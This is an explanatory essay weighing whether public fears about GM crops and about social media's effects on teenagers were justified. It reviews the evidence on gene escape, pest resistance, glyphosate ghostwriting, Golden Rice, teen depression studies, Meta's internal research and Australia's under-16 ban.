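Dozens of people reported allergic reactions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, tested the blood of 28 whose symptoms fitted an allergic reaction and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. An advisory panel cautioned that the test could have missed an allergy. The health fear was probably unfounded, but the Environmental Protection Agency had based its approval on a promise that farmers, grain stores and mills could not keep. It has since refused to approve a crop for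 animal feed unless it is also safe for people to eat.

Something similar happened to rice in 2006, when traces of an unapproved GM variety appeared in American long-grain rice and several countries restricted imports. Farmers lost money whether or not the rice made anyone ill, and in 2011 Bayer, which by then owned the variety, agreed to pay them up to $750 million.

Genes have also escaped into plants outside farms. In 2010, about 80% of the wild-growing canola that researchers tested along North Dakota roadsides carried a gene for herbicide tolerance. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* that they had found GM genes in traditional maize in Mexico, where farmers first bred the crop. Critics attacked their methods, and in 2002 the journal announced that the evidence had not justified publication. The critics were right to reject the paper's claim that the added genes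 were scattering through the maize's DNA. Its claim that the genes were present has held up better. A 2005 survey found none in the region, but a 2009 study by other researchers found them in some fields.

The claim that GM crops would spread beyond control was partly right. They have escaped repeatedly, and companies have failed to keep them apart from other crops. But the ecological disaster that some people predicted has not followed, and Gould's committee found no case in which a gene that spread from a GM crop to a wild relative had damaged the environment.

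### Weeds and insects adapt

In 1997 four Monsanto scientists argued in the journal *Weed Technology* that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate. Glyphosate kills a plant by blocking an enzyme that the plant needs to make some of its amino acids. Monsanto had spent years looking for a version of the enzyme that still worked in the presence of glyphosate before finding one in bacteria. The four scientists reasoned, plausibly, that if researchers had found such an enzyme so hard to obtain, one was unlikely to arise in weeds by chance.

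But weeds had other ways of surviving. In Palmer amaranth, a weed, Todd Gaines and colleagues found resistant plants with 5 to 160 times the normal number of copies of the enzyme's gene. These plants make so much of the ordinary enzyme that a normal dose of glyphosate cannot block it all. By the mid-2020s an international database listed more than 50 weed species with glyphosate-resistant populations. Australian scientists had already found resistant ryegrass when the Monsanto article appeared, so its reassurance was false.

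Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist and critic of GM crops, estimated that herbicide-tolerant crops raised American herbicide use by 239 million kilograms between 1996 and 2011, while Bt crops cut insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. His estimate depends on what farmers would have sprayed without GM crops, and weight is a poor measure of danger because glyphosate is less poisonous than some herbicides it replaced. But as weeds became resistant to glyphosate, many farmers went back to older chemicals. Seed companies sold them crops that tolerate one of these, dicamba, which drifted and damaged about 3.6 million acres of soybeans that could not tolerate it in 2017, according to a University of Missouri estimate.

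Regulators took insect resistance more seriously from the start. The EPA required farmers who planted Bt crops to grow some ordinary plants nearby as a refuge. Suppose one in a thousand copies of a gene carries resistance, and an insect needs two such copies to survive on Bt plants. Then only one insect in a million survives. Without a refuge, the survivors mate with each other and all their offspring are resistant. If there is a refuge, a survivor will almost certainly mate with one of the many ordinary insects from it, and their offspring will inherit only one resistant copy and die on the Bt plants.

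The method works only if farmers plant the refuges and the plants make enough toxin to kill insects with one copy of a resistance gene. In 2023, Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt crops, each covering one pest's response to one Bt toxin in one country. They found resistance strong enough to weaken the crop in 26 cases and no significant sign of resistance in 30. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, shows how much management matters. In India, where few farmers planted refuges, it became resistant within about a decade. American cotton growers used refuges and later released sterile moths, and the US government declared the pest eradicated from their fields in 2018.

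The fear that weeds and insects would adapt is borne out, although insects adapted more slowly where farmers and regulators had planned for it.

### Studies that found harm to other insects

In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. They had dusted the pollen on milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat, and 44% of the caterpillars died within four days. No caterpillars died on leaves with ordinary pollen or on leaves without pollen. Industry scientists and many academics complained that the experiment could not show whether the pollen was a danger in real fields, because the researchers had not measured how much they used.

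In 2001, American and Canadian scientists published a set of papers in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) showing that milkweed in and near maize fields rarely collected enough pollen from the common Bt varieties to harm monarchs. Pollen from one variety, Event 176, was much more poisonous, but farmers grew little of it and its maker soon gave it up. Losey's laboratory result was correct, but the danger to monarchs in the field was small.

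Monarchs may instead have suffered from the loss of milkweed, which grew among the maize and soybeans of the American Midwest until farmers began spraying whole fields with glyphosate. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the region lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Scientists still disagree about how much this contributed to the butterfly's decline, since monarchs also face bad weather and the loss of the Mexican forests where they spend the winter.

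In 2007, Emma Rosi-Marshall and colleagues reported in PNAS that caddisflies, stream insects that eat fallen leaves, grew less than half as fast on Bt maize leaves as on ordinary ones. Critics quickly wrote to the journal and to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the research, to condemn the work, as Emily Waltz described in *Nature* in 2009. They fairly objected that the Bt and ordinary maize came from different varieties, which could differ in more than the toxin. Later experiments mostly supported them, since insects also grew differently on different varieties of ordinary maize. But scientists who saw the critics' reaction might well have decided to study something else.

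Between 2000 and 2002, government-funded researchers in Britain planted half of each of about 200 fields with an ordinary crop and the other half with a GM crop that tolerated a herbicide. In beet and spring oilseed rape, the GM halves had fewer weeds, fewer seeds for birds and fewer butterflies. In maize, the GM halves had more wildlife, because farmers sprayed the ordinary maize with an especially harsh herbicide. The herbicides explained the differences in all three crops, so testing whether the plants themselves were poisonous would not have detected them.

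### Who owns the seed and who tests it

Mohorčich traces the first GM crops to small start-ups of the 1970s and 1980s, which larger firms later bought. Monsanto took over Calgene, the maker of the first GM tomato, in 1997, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that Bayer and Corteva supplied 72% of the country's maize seed and 66% of its soybean seed in 2018–20. It also calculated that seed prices for crops grown mostly from GM seed rose by 463% between 1990 and 2020, while the crop prices farmers received rose by 56%.

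Market power does not explain all of that increase, because farmers were buying better seed, which many chose to save labour and insecticide. The Nature Institute's *GM Crop Yields* notes that Gould's committee wanted more research on whether concentration in the seed market was affecting prices. But companies patent their GM seed and forbid farmers to save it for the next year, a restriction the US Supreme Court upheld unanimously in 2013. No company has sold "terminator" seeds, engineered so that their offspring cannot sprout, although many people feared this would happen. Otherwise, the prediction that a few firms would gain power over seed has come true.

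People also suspected, correctly, that regulators depended on the companies' own data. Since 1992, companies have voluntarily consulted the US Food and Drug Administration about new GM foods, sending it summaries of tests they have run or paid for. European regulators demand more tests but still get most of the results from the company seeking approval. Twenty-six American specialists in maize insects told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2009 that companies' seed contracts prevented them from doing independent research on important questions. Many would not give their names because they needed the companies' cooperation. The companies later agreed to allow more research.

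Regulators also rely on company data for medicines, and this does not inevitably bias the tests. With glyphosate, however, a company did more than supply data.

### The glyphosate review

In 2000 Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and two co-authors published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. In 2017 lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancer released internal Monsanto emails showing that company employees had written parts of the review without being named as authors.

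The journal retracted the review in December 2025, eight years later, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The editor also objected that the review's conclusions about cancer relied only on Monsanto's unpublished studies. The researchers who asked for the retraction in July 2025 were surprised to be the first. They point out in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that New Zealand's health service had cited the review in guidance for public health officers as recently as 2024.

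The retraction came too late to do the profession much credit. *Food and Chemical Toxicology* retracted Séralini's alarming paper as inconclusive after 14 months, but the reassuring paper was not retracted until eight years after the emails came out.

The retraction removes one piece of evidence that glyphosate doesn't cause cancer, but it does not show that it does. The EPA told The New Lede that it was reviewing more than 6,000 studies and that its new assessment would not rely on the retracted one (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while European and American regulators have judged it unlikely to cause cancer at the doses people receive. The largest study of people who use it, which followed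 about 54,000 American pesticide applicators, found no overall link with cancer in 2018. The question remains open for people who spray it heavily for years, and the evidence is more reassuring for people who only eat food with traces of it.

Some toxicologists, including Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the journal should reverse the retraction. Whether or not the science was sound, readers had a right to know who wrote the article. In June 2026 Retraction Watch reported that a publisher was investigating two more papers on glyphosate's safety over claims of ghostwriting, which their authors deny. People who distrusted company evidence about this herbicide had good reason to, although the retracted review was about the herbicide and not the GM crops it is used on.

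### A narrower question than the public was asking

In January 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 88% of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. This was the widest gap between the two groups on any question in the survey. Scientists and journalists have cited the figures ever since as proof that the public disagrees with the science.

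The scientists were right about food safety, but people could accept their answer and still object to patents, resistant weeds or Monsanto's power. The 2001 focus groups in five European countries found that officials tended to mistake such objections for ignorance. In the Pew survey, 67% of the public thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. Some of those people presumably doubted the experts' knowledge more than the food's safety.

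In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", with more than 600 meetings and some 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, and 93% thought the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest.

The people who attended meetings about GM crops that summer were not typical of the public. A separate poll of a representative sample found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% had no firm view. The organisers of "GM Nation?" had also recruited 77 ordinary people to discuss GM twice, two weeks apart, and learn about it in between. They came to see more potential benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries, but they also became more worried about the risks. If ignorance had been the main cause of their doubts, learning more should have made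 them less worried.

People also distrusted companies and governments, and facts about genes could not fix that. In 1996, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of denying the danger. Mohorčich quotes a north London woman who said that year, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." In the next three years, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Mohorčich concludes that a reputation for secrecy and aggression hurt GM companies, and that the backlash surprised them because they thought of their work as humanitarian.

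### Golden Rice

Fear has also kept people from using crops that could help them. Golden Rice contains genes from maize and a bacterium that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version in 2000, and researchers improved it greatly in 2005. The World Health Organization estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children went blind every year from lack of vitamin A, and that half of them died within a year of losing their sight.

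The owners of Golden Rice had agreed to provide it to poor farmers without licence fees, so no company stood to gain from selling it to them. Greenpeace still opposed it, arguing that it would open the way for other GM crops and distract from efforts to improve diets. In 2013 protesters destroyed a field trial of the rice in the Philippines.

Opponents do not deserve all the blame for the delay in introducing Golden Rice. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover pointed out in 2016 that the rice was not ready, because varieties in trials had yielded less than ordinary rice. That weakens the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman's estimate that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because of the delay. Their estimate assumes that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002.

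The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021. Greenpeace, the farmers' network Masipag and others then asked for a *writ of kalikasan*, a court order that protects the right to a healthy environment. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals granted it and revoked the permit, according to PhilRice, the state institute that developed the Philippine variety. The order also stopped a Bt aubergine. In August the court dropped one item from its order but kept the ban, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, the Inquirer reported.

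No crop, including ordinary rice, could meet that standard, because scientists can show that a harm is unlikely or small but not that it is impossible. Meanwhile, the Philippines grows 741,000 hectares of GM maize, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The country's science academy, NAST PHL, protested in *766 more National Scientists, Academicians and top scientists signed* that the ruling unnecessarily delayed useful crops.

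PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025 and appears not to have ruled since, so the lower court's order still applies. In April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). This is an account by ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, of a seminar it held that autumn for Philippine judges, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. An industry association helped to organise the seminar, and Bayer had helped with a similar workshop in 2025. The science taught there may well have been correct, but helping to teach biotechnology to judges while such a case is before them is likely to confirm what opponents already suspect about the companies.

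The ban harms people, though nobody can say exactly how much. PhilRice expected Golden Rice to supply up to half of a young child's average vitamin A needs, but vitamin capsules and other foods can supply it too. The evidence is clearer for aubergines. Farmers in Bangladesh already grow a Bt variety, and a randomised trial with about 1,200 of them found that it cut pesticide spending by roughly half.

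### Europe's new rules for edited plants

The European Union has kept GM crops almost entirely out of its fields, but in June 2026 it relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants. The law covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis, which adds a gene from another plant that the plant could have bred with. The new rules will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then the old GM rules cover these plants, according to the European Commission.

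The law sorts the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and these will need only a check that they qualify. Category 2 covers the rest, which must still pass a safety assessment and carry a label, and countries may ban farmers from growing them. Defra, Britain's environment ministry, describes the first category as similar to England's rules for "precision bred" plants in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

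The law reflects some of the old fears more than others. On safety, legislators accepted the experts' argument that what has changed in a plant matters more than how it was changed. But any plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide goes into category 2 rather than category 1, however small the edit, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). These two traits led to the resistant weeds and insects, so the record of the first GM crops has directly shaped the law.

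Legislators did less about the power of seed companies. Developers must declare their patents when they apply for category 1 status, and the Commission will oversee a voluntary code of conduct on fair licensing. The Commission must also study how patents affect the market. Applicants will still supply the evidence regulators use to decide.

Bags of category 1 seed must carry a label so that farmers can choose, and organic farmers may not use the seed. Food made from the plants will not need a label. Campaigners think this takes away a choice that shoppers had, and a coalition of plant breeders, farmers and food businesses has challenged the law at the European Court of Justice, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*.

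England has faced the same objection. *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules* (Case, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a High Court judge ruled that officials had wrongly advised ministers about their powers to require labels and tracing for gene-edited food. The court was due to decide on a remedy after a hearing in November, and *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) said the challenge could force changes to the rules.

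## Were parents wrong to fear social media?

Parents were right that social media harms some teenagers and right to distrust at least one of the companies behind it. It is still unclear whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression, as some psychologists believe. In experiments, people who give up social media for a few weeks feel slightly better on average.

Most scientists thought GM food was safe, and much of the public did not. But scientists who study social media disagree with one another, so parents could find experts to support almost any view.

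### Screens, radio and comic books

In December 2016 a group of writers, psychologists and heads of charities warned that British children's health was declining, partly because of "increasingly screen-based lifestyles". Scientists from several countries replied in The Guardian on 6 January 2017, in a letter reprinted in *Screen time guidelines need to be built on evidence, not hype* (Crick, 2017). They compared the worry with earlier moral panics (public alarms out of proportion to the harm) and recalled that Socrates had feared writing would make people forgetful. They wrote that the idea that screens are inherently harmful is "simply not supported by solid research and evidence". They wanted the government to fund better research before it issued guidelines.

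That was a fair description of the evidence in 2017, and the scientists did not claim that screens were safe. But they also accused the other side of "scaremongering" without good evidence that it was wrong. Two years later the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH), the professional body for British children's doctors, told parents that people often overstated the evidence of harm, and declined to recommend a limit on screen time.

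*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), traces the history of such alarms. It begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to alcoholics. People had already worried about "reading mania" when novels became popular in the eighteenth century. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, which helped to bring in restrictions on them, and television became the next source of alarm.

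Orben thinks these alarms follow a cycle. People worry about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect children, so they start over. Before they finish, people have begun worrying about a newer technology instead.

Unlike radio, social media lets strangers send messages to children and can learn what keeps each child using it, so it may not look as innocent in fifty years as radio does now. Orben herself warned that someone would eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and that by the time scientists had proved the harm, people might depend on it too much to change it. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that research on digital harms is too slow to let governments hold companies to account.

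### As bad as potatoes

The most influential dismissal of these fears came in 2019, when Orben and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, published *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*. They analysed two American surveys and one British one, which together covered 355,358 adolescents. Such surveys contain dozens of questions about mood and technology, and researchers can combine them in many defensible ways and report whichever result they prefer. Orben and Przybylski set out to test every reasonable combination, but the British survey allowed more than 600 million, so they tested about 20,000 of those.

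Orben and Przybylski found that teenagers who used more technology reported slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on other parts of teenagers' lives. In one American survey, eating potatoes was linked to lower well-being almost as strongly as technology use was, and the link with being bullied was more than four times as strong as the link with technology use. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a stronger link than technology use. *Wired* reported that screens might be as bad for mental health as potatoes. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were "too small to warrant policy change".

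*Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's doctoral thesis based on the study, softened this to "probably too small". The chapter also makes clear that 0.4% was the typical result in the British survey, the highest of the three surveys' typical results, and not an upper limit. When Orben looked only at hours on social media in that survey, the figure was 0.9%. The potato comparison used an average of television and electronic devices, and television had almost no link with well-being. The link for devices alone was about 1.7 times as strong as the one for potatoes.

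Other choices made the link weaker. In the British data it almost disappeared when Orben adjusted for family circumstances, such as income and how close the teenager was to their parents. This suggests that family life explains much of the link, but if social media comes between teenagers and their parents, the adjustment would also remove some real harm. The link was also weaker when parents rated their children's well-being than when teenagers rated their own. Perhaps gloomy teenagers exaggerate both their unhappiness and their screen time, or parents don't notice their children's unhappiness.

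### What a share of variation can show

If technology use explains 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, guessing each teenager's well-being from their technology use is only slightly more accurate than guessing the average every time (the total squared error shrinks by 0.4%). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* explains that knowing a teenager's screen time would not help much in predicting their well-being. But something that predicts well-being poorly can still do serious harm.

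Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers use social media heavily. Heavy use lowers the well-being of 20 of them by one standard deviation, enough to move a typical teenager from the middle of the range to the bottom sixth, and doesn't affect the other 80. Average well-being falls by 0.2 standard deviations among the heavy users, but by only 0.02 among all 1,000. If *p* is the share of heavy users and *d* is the gap in standard deviations between their average and everyone else's, heavy use explains *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² of the variation in well-being, which here is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2², or 0.36%. In a country with five million teenagers, the same rates would mean 100,000 badly harmed, and heavy use would still explain less than 0.4% of the variation.

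The same 0.36% would appear if social media made every heavy user slightly less happy, or if it harmed nobody and unhappy teenagers used it more. Because the figure is consistent with both, it could not show that policy was unnecessary.

In a well-known example from medicine, American researchers in the 1980s gave about 22,000 male doctors either aspirin or a placebo. Among those who took aspirin, 104 had heart attacks, compared with 189 in the placebo group. Aspirin prevented almost half of the heart attacks, but it explained only about 0.1% of the variation in who had one.

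Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zach Rausch are the best-known researchers on the other side. *The Case Against Social Media*, in their newsletter After Babel, cites a 2019 study by Yvonne Kelly and colleagues of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Depression was roughly twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for less than one. The study used the same British survey as Orben and Przybylski, and both results can be correct. If a fifth of teenagers were heavy users, and 20% of them were depressed compared with 10% of the rest, heavy use would explain only 1.5% of the variation in who was depressed. But if heavy use caused the whole gap, it would account for one in six cases of depression.

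Some studies have looked for the vulnerable minority directly. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, asked Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week how they felt. After scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 10% worse, and the rest no different. A later study, *Changing or stable*, measured the same teenagers' reactions at two times and found that those who reacted worst the first time were mostly not those who reacted worst the second time. If that pattern holds, vulnerable teenagers will be hard to identify in advance. But a bad mood after scrolling is not depression, and these studies were not designed to detect harm that builds up over years.

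### Did social media cause the rise in teenage depression?

In the United States, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% around 2010 to about 20% in 2021. The psychologist Jean Twenge blamed smartphones in a 2017 article in *The Atlantic*, and Haidt developed the argument in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. They point out that the rise began when teenagers got smartphones, that it was largest among girls, and that similar rises occurred in several other countries. Better detection by doctors could explain some of the rise in diagnoses, but surveys that ask teenagers directly also found more depression.

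Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed the book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024). She wrote that the claim of an epidemic caused by technology "is not supported by science". Researchers who had looked for large effects had found small or mixed associations, or none. But she also thought the platforms needed considerable reform. She had been blunter after the 2019 study, when NetFamilyNews quoted her as saying, "The real threat isn't smartphones. It's this campaign of misinformation".

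Timing alone is weak evidence, because many other things changed in the 2010s. International evidence also complicates Haidt's case. In *World Happiness Report 2026*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) found that young people had become less happy since 2006–10 in North America, Australia, New Zealand and Western Europe, but not in the rest of the world, where young people use social media about as much. In their summary, they describe heavy use as an important part of the explanation in some countries, but in their chapter on international evidence, they find that differences in social media use do not account for the large drops in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. In a survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, a sense of belonging at school had about six times as much influence on life satisfaction as social media did.

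In the same international survey, the heaviest users were more likely than light users to be either very dissatisfied or completely satisfied with their lives. Those who used social media for less than an hour a day were the happiest on average, ahead even of those who never used it, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *Complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026). That could mean a little social media is good for teenagers, or that those who avoid it completely differ in other ways.

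In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the same volume, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media substantially increased mental illness in many Western countries. They can answer the international evidence by arguing that the harm depends on culture, for example on how much time teenagers still spend with their families. But that would mean something besides social media also contributes to the decline in teenagers' mental health. Depression among American teenagers has also fallen, to about 15% in 2024, although they still use social media heavily.

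Researchers also disagree about whether social media use or depression comes first. Odgers argues that teenagers who are already struggling turn to social media. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, an article in Haidt and Rausch's newsletter After Babel, calls this idea "reverse predictability". Haidt and Rausch dispute it, citing an American study of 6,595 adolescents in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, and another in which earlier symptoms did not predict later use. Both studies count against Odgers's argument, but neither can rule out a third cause, such as trouble at home, that leads first to more scrolling and then to depression.

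Haidt and Rausch also accuse their critics of "blending" social media with other technologies, or teenage girls with adults, which would make any harm look smaller. That criticism fits the potato comparison, which averaged devices with television. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) say it doesn't apply to their own work on internet use, because their critics misread how they handled the data.

### When Facebook reached the colleges

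Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found a better way to separate cause from coincidence. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to American colleges one group at a time, until it admitted the general public in September 2006. The economists combined the dates when it reached 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' health. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that were still waiting. This removes the effects of permanent differences between colleges and of anything that affected all students at once, such as a recession. It assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed in the same way at both groups of colleges.

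Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which economists calculated was equivalent to raising the number with depression from 25 to 27 in every hundred. The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and these students were also more likely to be diagnosed with depression and take antidepressants. Students who lived off campus and missed the parties there suffered more than others, and Facebook changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. These findings suggest that Facebook led students to compare their own social lives unfavourably with other people's.

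This is the strongest evidence that social media can harm a minority while barely changing the average. Braghieri and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The participants were college students rather than 13-year-olds and reported their own symptoms, and the Facebook of 2004–06 lacked many features of today's platforms. Under what the researchers call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, which would leave most of the rise to other causes.

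### Paying people to leave

Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They reported in 2020 that this raised well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts. Before the 2020 presidential election, a larger team that included Allcott ran two experiments with a total of about 35,000 users. Giving up Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.04. With an effect of 0.06, a randomly chosen person who left would feel better than a randomly chosen person who stayed only about 52% of the time. The benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to go mainly to women under 25.

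Participants in these experiments know they have given something up, and may report feeling better because they expect to. But their friends are still online. A teenager who leaves alone may miss the group chat, whereas if a whole school left, its pupils might see more of each other. Haidt and Rausch point out that experiments on individuals could therefore miss much of the benefit. They cite a review by Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues of 32 experiments, and say that it found "substantial" improvements. The large experiments found much smaller ones.

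In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, almost the same as in Allcott's first experiment and in the study of Facebook at colleges. The uncertainty ranged from just below zero to about 0.2, so he reported that the average was not significantly different from zero. People on both sides treated this as a null result, but it fitted a small harm at least as well as no effect.

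Rausch and Haidt re-analysed the experiments by length. Participants tended to feel worse in experiments that asked them to stop using social media for a day or less, perhaps because of something like withdrawal, and better in those that lasted a week or more. This pattern is plausible, but Rausch and Haidt divided up the data after seeing the results, which is the kind of flexibility that Orben and Przybylski wanted to avoid. Critics also disputed the figures that Ferguson had taken from some of the studies. The more recent large experiments avoid these problems, and they found a small average benefit from leaving social media.

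### Panels that disagreed

In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which had also reviewed GM crops, concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. But the committee did not conclude that social media was harmless, and it recommended industry standards and better access for researchers to the companies' data. Seven months earlier the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, had warned that nobody could yet call social media sufficiently safe for children.

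The two statements are compatible, since it can be true both that nobody has proved harm to the population and that nobody has proved safety. Parents could understandably hear a contradiction, though. In Helliwell and colleagues' volume, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three high-profile reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources. Experts who start with different studies will often reach different conclusions.

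In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues published a consensus statement from more than 120 researchers, who judged 26 claims about phones, social media and teenagers. More than nine in ten agreed that teenagers' mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use was associated with attention problems and addiction-like behaviour. They also agreed that the evidence for age limits and school phone bans was only preliminary. Haidt was a co-author, and researchers who doubted his case may have been less willing to take part, so the panel's agreement doesn't show that the whole field agrees.

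British doctors have become more worried. In January 2026 the president of the RCPCH, which had played down the evidence in 2019, and other leading doctors wrote to ministers about excessive screen time and harmful content. According to RCPCH (2026), they wrote after clinicians described "horrific cases" they had treated. Doctors rarely see the children who don't come to harm, so their testimony shows that serious harm happens, but not how often.

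### What the companies knew

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was studying the same questions in private. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one company survey, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their problems with body image worse, and 20% said it made them better. In March that year Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health.

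Meta replied that the samples were small and that the question had gone only to girls who already had such problems. Meta was right that a survey like this cannot show that Instagram caused the problems, because it measures what girls believe, but parents still had a right to know about those beliefs.

Another internal survey covered events, which people can report more reliably than causes. According to After Babel, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days, and 10.8% had suffered cyberbullying. An employee of Snap, which owns Snapchat, wrote that the company received about 10,000 reports of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) a month, and that these were probably a small fraction of the total.

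Court filings made public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, an experiment Meta ran in 2020. Users who gave up Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and did not publish the result. One employee warned that by keeping quiet, the company would be acting like tobacco companies. The filings also allege that Meta told Congress it could not measure whether its products harmed teenage girls.

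Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. The filings came from lawyers suing the company, who chose which documents to quote, and the experiment lasted only a week. Its result also pointed in the same direction as the one Allcott's team published the same year, so publishing it would not have alerted outside scientists to a completely new danger. But Meta had evidence against its own public position, and it should have published both the result and its doubts about the method.

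### The 2026 trials

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, according to After Babel. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a young woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jurors also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The damages came to $6 million, and the judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

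Meta and YouTube both appealed the verdict in July. Meta disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed a few days after Meta, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Thousands of similar cases are pending.

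A jury decides whether a company is responsible for harm to one person, based on the evidence each side's lawyers present. It cannot settle whether social media harms teenagers in general. American juries have also awarded large sums to people who blamed Roundup for their cancer, and scientists still disagree about whether it causes cancer. The social media verdicts are more useful as evidence of how the companies behaved, because jurors saw internal documents that outside researchers had never seen.

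### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Companies that systematically fail to keep children off their platforms can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, a maximum the government plans to double. In October 2024 more than 140 experts had signed an open letter calling the idea "too blunt an instrument".

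One argument for a law is that parents cannot solve the problem individually. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students would have to be paid about $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but many would pay to have everyone leave, including themselves. Parents are in a similar position if their child would be the only one in the class without an account.

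Most Australian under-16s still use social media despite the ban. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, according to the regulator's first figures. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. The regulator blamed the platforms for weak age checks and is investigating five of them.

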